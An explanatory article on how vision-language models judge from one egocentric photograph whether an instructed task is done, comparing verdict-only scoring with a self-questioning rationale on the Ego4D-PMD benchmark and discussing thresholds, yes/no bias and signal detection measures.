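# Judging from One Image Whether a Task Is Done: Vision-Language Models With and Without a Rationale

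## The task, the photographs and the two ways of asking

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and produces text. It can be used to judge whether a person has finished a practical task. In the simplest version, the model receives a single photograph and a short instruction, and has to answer whether the person has done what the instruction says. For example, the photograph might show a pair of hands and some fabric on a table, and the instruction might be "Fold the cloth". The yes-or-no answer is a task-completion judgement. The photograph is an egocentric image, meaning one taken from the viewpoint of the person doing the work. It is usually a frame of video from a head-mounted camera.

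Researchers call the problem procedural mistake detection. The "procedure" is the instruction, and a "mistake" is any image that does not show the instruction successfully carried out. If the instruction is to fold a cloth, an image of a cloth that nobody has started to fold counts as a mistake, and so does an image of a neatly folded newspaper.

A tester can ask the model for only a verdict, or can also require a rationale, which is text supporting the verdict, such as a few observations about what is on the table. A rationale can come before or after the verdict. In a rationale-free evaluation, the tester scores a verdict that the model gives directly. In a rationale-producing evaluation, the model must write a rationale first, and the tester scores the verdict that follows. *Transparent and Coherent Procedural Mistake Detection* (Storks, Bar-Yossef and colleagues, 2024) tested four vision-language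 models both ways on the same set of photographs, and the accuracy changed. The largest of the four, OpenAI's GPT-4o, got 69.2% of the verdicts right without a rationale and 55.4% with one, on a test where guessing would get 50% right.

### Where the supporting text sits

A language model writes its output one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each new token depends on the input and everything the model has written so far. Text can therefore change a verdict only if it comes before the verdict. For this reason, it helps to distinguish four arrangements.

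In the simpler of the two ways of asking, the model receives the frame and the question and answers only yes or no. Any weighing of evidence happens inside the network and leaves no text for a person to read.

A tester can instead ask the model for a rationale before the verdict. Storks and colleagues did this with a self-dialog, in which the model generates yes-no questions about the image, answers them, and then judges the task with those questions and answers as part of its input. For the cloth, the questions might be whether the picture shows a cloth and whether the cloth is lying flat. Good answers give the model more information for its verdict, but wrong answers also become part of the input, and the model has no outside check on them.

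Other systems produce a verdict and then an explanation. In *MALLVI* (Taji, Mahdinezhad Kashani and colleagues, 2026), several cooperating models control a robot arm. One of them, the Reflector, receives an image of the scene after each subtask, decides whether the subtask succeeded, and explains any failure in ordinary language. The system then reruns the component at fault. Such an explanation can help an engineer or another program. But if the model writes it after committing to "failed", the explanation played no part in the verdict and may not describe what led to it.

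The remaining arrangement is a verdict after hidden thinking, which is reasoning text that a model generates before its visible answer, whether or not anyone asked for a rationale. Developers now train many models to work this way. When a tester asks such a model for only a yes or no and gets one, the test appears to be verdict-only but is close to rationale-then-verdict. Storks and colleagues took the verdict from the probabilities that the model assigned to "Yes" and "No" as the very next token, which left no room for hidden thinking.

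### Who needs the verdict

The most obvious use is a task-guidance assistant, a program that watches someone cook or repair something and helps them through it. It has to know when a step is finished before offering the next one, and notice when a step has gone wrong. *GuideMe* (2026), a study of assistants that follow streaming video, includes an example in which a user plans to make a microwave mug pizza and asks to hear about any mistakes along the way. At about three minutes, the reference answer is to stop the user, who is about to add salt, and ask for a clean, dry measuring spoon. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro began its response with "Perfect" and went on to the baking soda, while OpenAI's GPT-5.2 produced nothing. One example measures very little, and this one comes from video and involves a mistake that hasn't fully happened yet. But it does show an assistant treating the work so far as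 fine and carrying on, an error that would bother a cook.

The opposite error is also a problem, because an assistant that keeps calling finished steps unfinished soon becomes a nuisance. People vary a good deal in how much interruption they will tolerate.

Robots need the same judgement about their own work. Taji and colleagues ran their system with and without the Reflector, on real tasks with twenty attempts each. Without it, success at stacking blocks fell from 90% to 60%, and success at rearranging objects fell from 75% to 45%. Removing the Reflector also removed the retries that it triggers, so these figures measure the combined effect of checking and retrying. The difference was small on some easier simulated tasks, such as putting an object in a drawer, which succeeded 94% of the time with the Reflector and 89% without it.

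A third use is in training. A robot or simulated agent that learns by trial and error needs a signal for when it has succeeded, and in most real settings nobody can write a simple rule that supplies one. A model that could give a reliable yes or no from the result would supply that signal, and could also grade agents after training.

### Two early tests that asked only for the verdict

Du, Konyushkova and colleagues (2023) started from that training problem in *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors*. They recast success detection as visual question answering. The model receives some images and a question of the form "Did the person successfully scoop the ice cream?", and answers yes or no without being asked for reasons. They used a three-billion-parameter version of DeepMind's Flamingo and trained it further on human-labelled examples.

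They tested it in three settings and reported balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on successes and the accuracy on failures, so guessing scores 50% even if one outcome is much more common. In a simulated playroom, Flamingo reached 83.4% on new episodes of familiar tasks and 59.3% on tasks absent from training. People score about 88% in the playroom because they disagree about some episodes. With a real robot arm handling gears, Flamingo scored between 82% and 96%, depending on the gear and whether the arm was inserting or removing it.

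The third setting is the most like the cloth task. Du and colleagues took clips from Ego4D, a large public collection of first-person video of everyday activities. Annotators had marked the moment when an object begins to change state, and an earlier moment. Du and colleagues treated the start of the change as the point of success and used frames from before the earlier mark as failures. Flamingo scored 50% without extra training, 52% with four worked examples in the prompt, and 62% after training on this kind of data. The trained model scored 99% on its training clips, so it could memorise which clips were successes but carried little of that over to new videos.

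For *Can Foundation Models Watch, Talk and Guide You Step by Step*, Bao, Yu and colleagues (2023) recorded 56 cooking sessions, nearly ten hours in all. In each, a user wearing an augmented-reality headset made one of three recipes while an instructor watched the camera feed and talked them through it. The instructor had the full recipe and the user only a simplified one, so that mistakes would happen naturally. At 5,921 points in the recordings, the researchers gave ChatGPT the recipe, the conversation so far and some information about the current frame, and asked a list of questions. One was whether the user had made a mistake, yes or no, and if so of which kind. The prompt did not ask for a reason, but the answer was not quite a bare verdict, because the question about mistakes came fourth, after ChatGPT had already written what, if anything, it would tell the user.

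The version of ChatGPT in the study could not take images, so it could receive a frame only as text. In one condition, a captioning model, BLIP-2, described the scene. In another, separate vision models named the object in the user's hands and its state. In a third, ChatGPT got no visual information. In all three conditions, ChatGPT identified the current recipe step noticeably better than chance but struggled to detect mistakes. It did about as well without visual information as with it. One person checked a sample of the BLIP-2 captions and found only about a quarter of them accurate. The object descriptions were right about 70% of the time.

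This is weak evidence about whether a model can judge a photograph, because the model that gave the verdict never received one. It does suggest that the quality of an intermediate description matters. ChatGPT did worse and less consistently with the captions than with the object descriptions, and Bao and colleagues suspected that generic or invented captions were the cause. The captioner also didn't receive the instruction, so even a true caption such as "the user is preparing food" could omit the detail needed for the verdict. In the self-dialog of Storks and colleagues (several of whom also worked on the cooking study), the model has the instruction when it writes its questions.

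### Building the test set

Storks and colleagues used single images because, in preliminary trials, the open video models available to them often confused information from different parts of a clip and could not determine an object's final state. They also wanted more variety than a handful of recipes, and fewer mistakes that depend on temperature, timing or small measurements. Like Du and colleagues, they used Ego4D. For each short action, its portion on hands and objects provides a written narration, a time just before the action, a time at which it is complete, and category labels for the verb and the noun. From these they built a benchmark called Ego4D for Procedural Mistake Detection, or Ego4D-PMD.

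Each successful example pairs the frame at the annotated end of an action with the action's narration. Software turns the narration into an instruction, so "Someone washes the lettuce" becomes "Wash the lettuce". To create an example of a mistake, Storks and colleagues kept the instruction and swapped the frame. They took the new frame either from the same clip before the action, or from the end of another clip with a different verb, noun or both. One of their illustrations, which uses a cloth, shows how far each kind of mistake is from the target.

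| Kind of item | What the frame comes from, when the instruction is to fold a cloth | Images in the test sample |
|---|---|---|
| Success | The end of a clip of someone folding a cloth | 1,000 |
| Incomplete | The same clip, before the folding | 194 |
| Wrong verb | The end of a clip of someone wringing a cloth | 108 |
| Wrong noun | The end of a clip of someone folding paper | 344 |
| Wrong verb and noun | The end of a clip of someone opening a notepad | 354 |

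Ego4D's verb and noun categories are coarse, and two clips with the same label may involve different things. To find mismatched clips, Storks and colleagues therefore ran a program over each narration to pick out the action and the objects involved, and matched on those. They left out verbs such as "take" and "put" when looking for mismatches, because people take and put things during almost any other action, and a frame from a supposedly different clip could easily show the original instruction fulfilled. For a similar reason, they checked that the original action had not happened earlier in the video that supplied the new frame. Not every clip has a suitable partner of every kind, and wrong-verb partners were the hardest to find.

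The full collection has about 73,000 successes and 159,000 mistakes. The test set has roughly 52,000 items, and Storks and colleagues randomly drew 2,000 of them to save computing time, half successes and half mistakes. The sample still covers 71 verb categories and 257 noun categories. Because it is balanced, a model that always answers "yes" scores 50%.

Storks and colleagues also discarded many clips. They excluded narrations that did not describe a visible physical change, which ruled out social interactions, dealings with animals, the use of electronic devices, and movements too vague to verify ("Move plate"). They removed clips that were too dark, and clips whose before and after frames were nearly identical by a numerical measure of similarity, since no judge could tell such a pair apart. If the same action had occurred earlier in the video, as when someone rolls one ball of dough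 after another, they dropped the later clip, because a finished ball on the table might belong to the previous round. They picked the least blurred of several candidate frames around each annotated moment, and removed a few corrupted or distorted videos by hand.

The remaining photographs are cleaner than raw video but somewhat artificial. The people in the wrong-noun photographs made no mistake. Someone folding paper meant to fold paper, and there is an error only because someone else later paired the photograph with an instruction about a cloth. The cooking sessions of Bao and colleagues contain mistakes made by people trying to follow an instruction, such as adding too much water or using the right ingredient in the wrong state. Ego4D-PMD has few near misses like these. The closest are its "incomplete" frames, but they come from before the action, so they will seldom show a half-folded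 cloth.

### What one frame leaves out

Many instructions describe an event, but a photograph records only the state of a scene at one moment. For example, one item in Ego4D-PMD reads "Drop the bottle of mustard on the countertop". The frame at the end of that action can show a bottle on a countertop, but not whether it was dropped there or was already there. For "Pick up a sink brush from the kitchen slab", a hand holding a brush is good evidence that someone picked it up, but no evidence that it came from the slab. In such cases, anyone judging the photograph can only check that it is consistent with the instruction and assume that the rest happened as described.

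Other facts are hard or impossible to see in a photograph for simpler reasons. Storks and colleagues mention amounts and weights, which a viewer could perhaps read from a measuring spoon during the action but hardly from the bowl afterwards. Photographs don't record temperature or sound. The camera follows the wearer's head, so the relevant object may be outside the frame or hidden behind a hand. Storks and colleagues acknowledge that single frames represent actions poorly, and they designed their filters to reduce this problem. They suggest that a practical assistant should sometimes ask the user, for instance, whether they used three tablespoons.

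These limits apply equally whether a model gives only a verdict or first asks and answers its own questions. A self-dialog can direct the model's attention to something in the image that it would have missed, but it cannot recover details the image doesn't show. If the model asks about a missing detail, it still has to give some answer.

### A judge that only looks for the object

An idealised judge illustrates one consequence of the test sample's composition. Suppose the judge answers "done" if the object named in the instruction is in the picture and "not done" if it is absent, regardless of whether the cloth is folded. Suppose also that the object is visible in every success and absent from every frame from a clip with another noun.

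The judge then gets all 1,000 successes right. It also gets the 344 wrong-noun frames and the 354 frames with both verb and noun wrong, because there is no cloth in any of them. It fails on the 194 incomplete frames and the 108 wrong-verb frames, where the cloth is present and the rule gives "done". Its score is

(1,000 + 698) / 2,000 = 84.9%.

That is far above any of the actual results. The best model score that Storks and colleagues report is GPT-4o's 69.2%, and a majority vote of three people was right on 72.0% of the 100 images they judged. If checking for the object were as easy as the example supposes, any of these judges could have scored higher by ignoring whether the task was done and checking only for the cloth.

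The most likely explanation is that the two assumptions often fail, since nothing in the construction of the test set guarantees them. No step confirmed that the object is visible at the end of a successful action. It may be small, covered by a hand or out of view. Storks and colleagues describe a success in which a trowel is in a bin, as instructed, but the model LLaVA fails to find it, perhaps because the trowel is tiny and blends into the background. There was also no step to confirm that the object is absent from the wrong-noun frames. The other video was checked only to make sure that the original action had not taken place earlier in it, so there could still be a cloth in the room. Kitchens and workshops are cluttered, and a clip of someone folding paper may well have a towel in it. The labels also depend on the narrators' choice of words, so an object that one narrator called a napkin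 could pass for the cloth in another narrator's instruction.

Now suppose the idealised judge's object check is right on only a fraction *r* of the frames, whatever their kind. On the 1,698 frames where the rule works, the judge is right whenever the check is. On the other 302, it is right only when the check fails, because it then misses a cloth that is there and correctly answers "not done" by luck. Its score is therefore (1,698*r* + 302(1 − *r*)) / 2,000. This equals the human score of 72% when *r* is about 0.815, so an object check that fails on a little under one frame in five would be enough to bring the judge down to the human level.

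This does not show that people or models follow the object rule. Someone trying to judge completion will reject some true successes because the photograph does not prove them, and will lose points they would have kept by following the rule. Low scores can come from unclear images, doubtful labels, or judges who require evidence that one photograph cannot give, and overall accuracy does not show which.

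It also measures little of the ability that the task is named for. Only 194 of the 2,000 images require a judge to tell a finished action from one that has not happened yet. A judge that called all 194 a success but got every other image right would still score 90.3%. The Ego4D clips of Du and colleagues test this ability much more strictly. All their failure examples come from before the action, usually with the same objects in view, so the object rule would score about 50% on them. Flamingo scored the same without extra training, as one would expect from a model that recognised the objects but not the outcome, or from one that recognised nothing useful.

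When accuracy on Ego4D-PMD changes with the way of asking, the model may be better or worse at judging whether the cloth is folded, or only at noticing that there is a cloth. Breaking the results down by kind of mistake would help to distinguish these two explanations. Storks and colleagues suggest such a breakdown as a source of further insight, but they report accuracy only for all kinds of mistake combined.

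## Asking for a verdict alone

In their rationale-free evaluation, Storks and colleagues based each verdict on the probabilities a model gave to "Yes" and "No", not on the word it wrote. They chose a separate cut-off for each model. With GPT-4o's cut-off, an image could count as showing a completed task even when "No" was forty times as likely as "Yes".

### From a photograph to a verdict

The short prompt contains a statement that the photo shows someone working on a procedure, the instruction (say, "Fold the cloth"), and a question about whether, based on the image, the procedure has "been successfully completed". It ends with "A:" so that the next token should be the answer. Storks and colleagues kept the wording as close as they could to the last question of their self-dialog, but left out the earlier questions and answers. The prompt includes no instruction for unclear photos.

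A language model computes a score, the logit, for every token that could come next. The softmax function turns such scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing by the total. Storks and colleagues applied it to just two tokens. If *s* stands for a token's score, the probability of a mistake is

*m* = e^*s*(No) / (e^*s*(Yes) + e^*s*(No)).

This gives the same result as dividing the model's ordinary probability for "No" by the sum of its probabilities for "No" and "Yes". If a model gives 54% to "No", 6% to "Yes" and the remaining 40% to other ways of starting a reply, *m* is 0.54 / 0.60, or 0.90. The calculation leaves out the other 40%, so *m* doesn't show how likely the model was to start its reply another way.

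The verdict is "mistake" if *m* is above the mistake threshold, τ, and "completed" otherwise. To set τ, Storks and colleagues ran each model on 500 validation images, half of them successes, and tried values from 0.01 upwards in steps of 0.01. They kept the value that gave the highest accuracy and used it unchanged on the 2,000 test images.

### The workaround for GPT-4o

This procedure needs the scores for "Yes" and "No", which are easy to get from a model running on one's own computers. Storks and colleagues used GPT-4o through Microsoft's Azure cloud service, whose programming interface (API) returns only the log probabilities of the 20 most likely tokens at each position. If only one of the two answers was on that list, they set the probability of the other to zero, which makes *m* exactly 0 or 1. If neither was on the list, they gave each a probability of 0.5.

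The first rule does little harm, because a token outside the top 20 is usually very unlikely. The second rule produces a verdict that does not depend on the photograph. With the thresholds that Storks and colleagues chose for GPT-4o, an *m* of 0.5 counts as "completed" when the model gives only a verdict and as "mistake" after a self-dialog. The second rule probably applied rarely, since the prompt clearly calls for a yes or a no.

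Azure's content filter also blocked some of the images, even with its threshold set to high, and these were skipped. The self-dialog run excluded 28 of the 500 validation images, either for this reason or because GPT-4o twice returned an empty response when it should have written a question. Storks and colleagues don't report this count for the verdict-only run, so GPT-4o's two scores may be based on slightly different sets of images.

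The effect can't be large enough to explain why GPT-4o scored 55.4% with a self-dialog and 69.2% without one. Even if the same share (5.6%) of the test images was missing, and GPT-4o would have got all of them right, its score with a self-dialog would rise only to 57.9%.

### The scores

| Model | Test accuracy, verdict alone | Tuned τ, verdict alone | Tuned τ, after a self-dialog |
|---|---|---|---|
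| InstructBLIP | 62.2% | 0.34 | 0.41 |
| LLaVA 1.5 | 66.1% | 0.77 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 64.6% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| GPT-4o | 69.2% | 0.98 | 0.19 |

All four models did better than guessing, but none did well. The three smaller models scored so close together that a different sample of images might change their ranking.

InstructBLIP and LLaVA 1.5 date from 2023 and have about seven billion parameters each. Llama 3.2 Vision, which has eleven billion, and the tested version of GPT-4o date from 2024. Storks and colleagues describe the verdict-only scores as a reference point and say they did not intend a rigorous study, because earlier work had already covered this way of asking.

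As of early December 2026, no later model appears to have a published score on Ego4D-PMD. The nearest later dataset, in *Mistake Attribution* (2025), also builds on Ego4D but uses video clips, and models judge separately whether the verb and the object of the instruction were carried out correctly. GPT-4o, again the general-purpose chat model in the study, got 52.5% of these judgements right on average, on data with roughly equal numbers of each answer.

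Newer models have done much better on related tasks. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of VLMs for Zero-shot Procedural Mistake Detection*, Ozsoy, Doorenbos and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3.5 models full videos of people following recipes. On one of two video datasets, the larger model averaged 84.1 on a measure of error detection, against 79.7 for the best system trained specifically for the task. On the other, it scored slightly below the trained systems. Their model divides each video into steps and labels every step, so it gives more than a single verdict.

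A robotics paper, *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026), is a closer match to the procedure of Storks and colleagues. It describes a model trained to judge from several video frames whether a robot had completed its task. The model writes no explanation, and its verdict comes from the scores of two tokens, "true" and "false", with a fixed threshold of 0.5. Its balanced accuracy was 95.2% on a kind of robot in its training data and 78.2% on robots and laboratories that were not in that data.

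Given these results, a current model would probably beat 69.2% on Ego4D-PMD.

### One image, two thresholds

For the image with a mistake probability of 0.90, the verdict is "mistake" when τ is 0.5 and "completed" when τ is 0.98. If the photograph does show a folded cloth, only the second verdict is right, although the model's output is identical in both cases.

In terms of the scores, the verdict is "mistake" when *s*(No) − *s*(Yes) is greater than ln(τ / (1 − τ)). This logarithm is 0 when τ is 0.5, about 3.9 when τ is 0.98 and about −1.5 when τ is 0.19. Tuning τ therefore has the same effect as raising or lowering the score for "No" by the same amount on every image. It can correct a general tendency to answer one way, but it can't help a model that gives finished and unfinished cloths the same probabilities.

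Signal detection theory, which psychologists use for yes-or-no judgements, separates these two things. Let *H* be the share of completed tasks that a judge calls completed, and *F* the share of mistakes that the judge also calls completed. In the notation of *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), a study of when language models decide to act, the two quantities are

d′ = z(*H*) − z(*F*) and c = −½[z(*H*) + z(*F*)],

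where z is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. Sensitivity, d′, measures how well the judge tells the two kinds of image apart. The criterion, c, measures the lean: here it is positive for a judge who is slow to say "completed" and negative for one who says it too easily.

Accuracy mixes the two, so Rayeed, Ma and colleagues (2026) used both measures in *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* when they asked models whether two photographs showed the same animal.

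In the simplest version of the theory, a judge with a d′ of 1 and no lean (c = 0) gets 69.1% right on a balanced test, about the same as GPT-4o. If d′ stays at 1 but c rises to 1, the judge accepts only 30.9% of the completed tasks and correctly rejects 93.3% of the mistakes. The lean alone lowers its accuracy by seven points, to 62.1%.

Chen's results include a real case of this size. On 268 attempts by a robot, Claude Opus 5.5 and a commercial model called TypeSafe Jev ranked successes above failures almost equally well, with AUROCs of 0.978 and 0.975. AUROC is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen success a higher probability of success than a randomly chosen failure. But with the threshold fixed at 0.5, their balanced accuracies were 91.9% and 82.9%.

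In their main comparison, Storks and colleagues tuned the threshold τ separately for each way of asking, which should remove most of the effect of a lean toward "Yes" or "No" from both scores. So a switch from saying "No" too often to saying "Yes" too often can't fully explain GPT-4o's lower accuracy with a self-dialog. Its probabilities must also have become worse at separating completed tasks from mistakes, unless the best τ for the validation images happened to suit the test images badly.

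### What the tuned thresholds suggest about bias

A tuned τ above 0.5 suggests that the model gives "No" too much probability (a no-bias), because accuracy improves when some of its weaker "No" answers count as "completed". A tuned τ below 0.5 suggests a yes-bias. By this reading, GPT-4o leaned strongly towards "No" when it gave only a verdict and towards "Yes" after a self-dialog. LLaVA leaned towards "No" both times, but less so after the self-dialog. Llama 3 went from nearly neutral to a mild yes-bias, while InstructBLIP's yes-bias weakened after the self-dialog.

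The exact numbers don't mean much, especially for GPT-4o. Storks and colleagues report an "information gain" for each model, which is 0 if the model always puts 50% on each answer and 1 if it is always certain. Without a rationale, InstructBLIP averaged 0.117, which is what a model would score by always putting about 70% on one answer. GPT-4o averaged 0.736, which corresponds to about 95%. If most of GPT-4o's mistake probabilities are close to 0 or 1, few images have a probability between 0.19 and 0.98. Moving τ across that range would then change few verdicts, and a handful of validation images could decide which value was best.

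Extreme probabilities like these are common in chat models. *Represented but misread* (2026), a study of yes-or-no judgements about texts, found that models gave more extreme odds after post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into an assistant. It also tested prompts meant to push the answers towards yes or no. In the 14 comparisons where the answers had room to move, the criterion, or lean towards one answer, shifted reliably every time, and the sensitivity in only three. The lean therefore depends on both the model and the prompt. A self-dialog adds a good deal of text to the prompt, so some change in the best τ was to be expected.

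A model's lean toward one answer can also have more than one cause. In the prompt of Storks and colleagues, "Yes" always means that the task is complete, so a model that tends to produce the word "No" would look the same as one with strict standards for completion. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) separated the word from the judgement by varying the wording of questions to ten language models, and found that the largest apparent biases came almost entirely from the form of the answer. Those questions were about moral dilemmas and had no images. A similar check could be run on the cloth by asking both whether the task is complete and whether it is still unfinished. A model with strict standards that answers "No" to the first question should answer "Yes" to the second, while one that favours the word "No" would tend to repeat it.

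### Bias in other tests of vision-language models

Studies usually find that models are biased toward answering "yes". In *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes*, Chan, Suresh and colleagues (2026) tested the seven-billion-parameter LLaVA 1.5, which Storks and colleagues also used, on six benchmarks. On three of them, the model answered "yes" more than 90% of the time, although "yes" was the correct answer to about half of the questions.

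They traced part of the problem to attention, which determines how much each part of the input affects the next token. In the last eight layers of the network, much of the attention went to the largely irrelevant text before the image. When they redirected it to the image and the question, LLaVA said "yes" less often on all six. They suggest that the model was relying on a coarse impression of the input. With the cloth, such a model could behave like the judge that only looks for the object.

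LLaVA's tuned threshold of τ = 0.77 on Ego4D-PMD suggests the opposite lean, though only indirectly. The two results are compatible if the lean depends on the question. The standard for a "yes" may be very different for "Is there a dog in the picture?" than for "Has the procedure been successfully completed?"

Training can also reverse the direction of a model's bias. *VaPR* (2025) found that LLaVA 1.5 and two generations of Qwen models favoured "Yes" on a benchmark of paired questions and images. After training on examples of better and worse responses, they answered "No" more often than "Yes". *VaPR* attributes the change to better perception and reasoning. That may be part of the explanation, but better perception should move answers to paired questions towards an even split, and these models went past it.

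A model judging whether a task is done can approve a failure or reject a success. *Let's Think in Two Steps* (2025) describes an "agreement bias" in models that check from a series of screenshots whether software agents have done what they were asked. These models tend to approve the agents' work. Wrong approvals are especially damaging if developers then train the agents on the approved attempts.

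By contrast, GPT-6 Astra rejected many true successes in *RUIBench* (2026), where it judged robot tasks from the last camera images. The rejections were on six tasks whose outcome is hard to see in a final image, such as playing a tune. On 23 other tasks, chosen because the judge could recognise success on them, it confirmed 95.4% of one robot-controlling agent's true successes and 98.7% of another's. GPT-6 Astra also gave a reason for each decision, so it might behave differently when asked for a verdict alone.

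Sometimes the instructions bias the judge toward one verdict. *PROVE* (2026), another study of robot tasks, uses a baseline prompt that requires the judge to return "FAILURE" if the evidence is insufficient to confirm success. This rule is sensible for a robot that can try again, but on Ego4D-PMD it would probably make the judge mark many successes as failures, because so many of the photographs are inconclusive.

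Irrelevant text can change a verdict. In *MM-SystemOneBias*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested five general-purpose vision-language models on tasks that included judging whether a robot had succeeded. Their method was much the same as that of Storks and colleagues, with no reasoning text and with normalised probabilities for the permitted answers. Adding unrelated background information changed an average of 14.9% of the answers. Storks and colleagues used only one wording for the verdict-only test, so some of the differences between their four models may come from how each responds to that wording.

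### If the written answer had counted

A person using GPT-4o sees only the word it writes and does not apply a threshold τ. If the model always writes its most likely token, and that token is "Yes" or "No", the written answer corresponds to τ = 0.5. For the image with a mistake probability of 0.90, GPT-4o would write "No", while the verdict-only score of Storks and colleagues would count its verdict as "completed". The 69.2% accuracy therefore includes a correction to GPT-4o's answers, and someone who simply asked it about a photograph might get a lower accuracy.

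Storks and colleagues report verdict-only accuracy only at the tuned threshold, so how much lower it would be for written verdicts is unknown. If GPT-4o's written verdicts were as biased as those of the judge with a *c* of 1, they would be right about 62% of the time. If its accuracy with a self-dialog stayed near 55%, the gap between the two ways of asking would shrink from about 14 points to 7. A large bias toward yes after the self-dialog could instead widen the gap.

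Reading the two tokens directly is also harder when a model produces hidden thinking first. Chen asked the four general chat models in his comparison, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, to give a numerical probability in the response, and applied the threshold to that number.

Designers who can obtain a model's probabilities could use a tuned τ, but they would need to tune it for the place where people will use the assistant. Chen's model was well calibrated on the familiar robot, meaning its probabilities matched the actual success rates, but it often underestimated the probability of success on unfamiliar robots. The best threshold also depends on how common mistakes are. Storks and colleagues tuned and tested on sets in which half the images showed mistakes, but most people who try to fold a cloth succeed. If nine steps in ten succeed and the model's probabilities are otherwise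 sound, Llama 3's threshold of 0.54 would have to rise to about 0.91.

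## Asking the model to question itself before the verdict

In the self-dialog test of Storks and colleagues, a model asks and answers up to ten yes-no questions about the photograph before its verdict counts. The closing question and scoring are much the same as in the verdict-only test. With the self-dialog, three of the four models got fewer test images right, yet all four became more confident.

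### The steps of the dialog

A single model does all the work, but its input changes from step to step. With the instruction "Fold the cloth", a round goes as follows:

1. The model receives the instruction and any earlier questions and answers, but not the photograph. It writes a new yes-no question, such as "Is there a cloth in the image?"
2. The model receives the photograph and the new question, but not the instruction or the earlier dialog. If "Yes" or "No" gets more than 60% of the probability that the two share, that answer goes into the dialog. Otherwise the entry is "Unsure".
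3. The model receives the photograph and the whole dialog, and must answer whether the person has completed the procedure. Its probabilities for "Yes" and "No" give the mistake probability, *m*.
4. If *m* meets a stopping rule, or the model has asked ten questions, the dialog ends and the mistake threshold τ turns this last *m* into the verdict. Otherwise a new round begins, with the questions and answers so far but without the verdict from step 3.

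Storks and colleagues left the photograph out of step 1 because the models' questions became much worse when it was included, and some were nonsense such as "Is is is is is?" Without it, a model gets information about the scene only from its own yes-no answers. If the photograph shows a neatly folded newspaper, the model would have to generate a question about a newspaper from only the words "Fold the cloth" and perhaps a "No" to its question about a cloth.

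Each question also had to begin with a form of "is", "does" or "has", end with a question mark and avoid the word "or". Storks and colleagues banned "successful", "successfully", "completed" and "procedure" so that a model would ask about physical details instead of repeating the closing question. The software kept up to four likely candidates, removed exact repeats of earlier questions and used the candidate the model gave the highest probability. The researchers couldn't impose these rules on GPT-4o, so they added a request for an appropriate yes-no question to its prompt.

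The process could still allow rewordings of an earlier question. For the task "Put the bolt remover in the lawn tractor", LLaVA generated separate questions about whether the tool was in the tractor, whether it was inside the tractor, and whether it was attached to the tractor. All three answers were "Unsure", and neither object was in the photograph.

The models also did worse at step 2 when they could use the earlier dialog. After several similar questions, a model that had been unsure of an answer would often become confidently wrong. *Instruction-tuned Self-Questioning Framework for Multimodal Reasoning* (2025) also leaves out the earlier dialog. One model writes sub-questions, and another answers each using only that sub-question and the image.

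Some newer evidence supports keeping the answers separate. *Read Together, Answer Apart* (2026) tested 14 vision-language models and found that 12 were less accurate when asked several questions about an image together than when asked each one alone. But the earlier questions also had some value. When the researchers prevented them from drawing on the image, accuracy on the later questions fell in all 14 models. Asking each question alone may therefore avoid some errors but lose some useful context.

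### A bottle on the countertop and on the floor

A sample dialog from Storks and colleagues shows how the steps can go wrong together. The instruction is "Drop the bottle of mustard on the countertop", and the photograph comes from the end of a successful attempt.

In the first round, LLaVA asked whether the bottle of mustard was on the countertop and correctly answered "Yes". The version of LLaVA in this example ended a dialog early only if *m* fell below 0.05, rose above 0.95 or stopped changing much. Evidently none of these happened after the first verdict, so the dialog continued.

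LLaVA then asked whether the bottle was on the floor and again answered "Yes". It answers each question without the earlier dialog, so it had no previous answer about the countertop to compare with this one. Only at step 3 did it receive both conflicting answers, along with the photograph. It could have relied on the photograph and disregarded the second answer, but it gave the verdict "mistake".

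### When the dialog stops

A dialog ends if *m* comes within ε of 0 or 1, or if it changes by less than δ twice in a row. Storks and colleagues chose ε and δ separately for each model using the validation images. LLaVA and Llama 3 used an ε of 0.05 and a δ of 0.1. InstructBLIP used a larger ε of 0.2, and GPT-4o used an ε of 0.1 and a δ of 0.4.

For GPT-4o, Storks and colleagues generated all ten rounds and applied the stopping rules afterwards, so they didn't have to rerun the model for each setting. With the chosen limits, GPT-4o averaged 1.84 questions per test image. Stopping after two small changes in a row requires at least three verdicts, so GPT-4o must often have stopped because its confidence was already high. InstructBLIP averaged 2.84 questions, LLaVA 3.25 and Llama 3 4.70.

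Storks and colleagues chose the limits to maximise a score that was higher for a correct verdict if the questions were relevant and the answers informative, as they defined those terms. Other limits might therefore have given somewhat higher accuracy. The team chose τ purely for accuracy, as in the verdict-only test.

### What happened to accuracy and confidence

The table gives the results on the 2,000 test images for the plain self-dialog, in which the model uses its own most likely question each time. Information gain again measures confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, and with a self-dialog it is averaged over the rounds.

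| Model | Accuracy, verdict alone | Accuracy, self-dialog | Information gain, verdict alone | Information gain, self-dialog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 62.2% | 63.5% | 0.117 | 0.263 |
| LLaVA 1.5 | 66.1% | 60.7% | 0.233 | 0.435 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 64.6% | 61.0% | 0.176 | 0.223 |
| GPT-4o | 69.2% | 55.4% | 0.736 | 0.793 |

When asked to question themselves before the verdict, GPT-4o lost 13.8 points, LLaVA lost 5.4 and Llama 3 lost 3.6. GPT-4o was the best of the four models with a verdict alone and the worst after a self-dialog, while InstructBLIP went from last to first. A developer who compared these models in only one of these ways could pick the wrong one for an assistant that works in the other.

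InstructBLIP is the exception, with a gain of 1.3 points, or 26 images. But on the 500 validation images its accuracy fell from 62.6% to 62.0%, or by three images, so the self-dialog probably made little difference to it. Llama 3 and GPT-4o did worse with the self-dialog on both sets, although GPT-4o's loss was smaller on the validation images, at 8.1 points.

Confidence rose in every case after the self-dialog. Without a rationale, LLaVA's information gain matches that of a model that always puts about 78% on one answer. After the self-dialog, the equivalent figure is 87%, even though LLaVA made more mistakes. In the most extreme case, GPT-4o's equivalent figure rose from about 95% to 97% while its share of correct verdicts fell to just over half.

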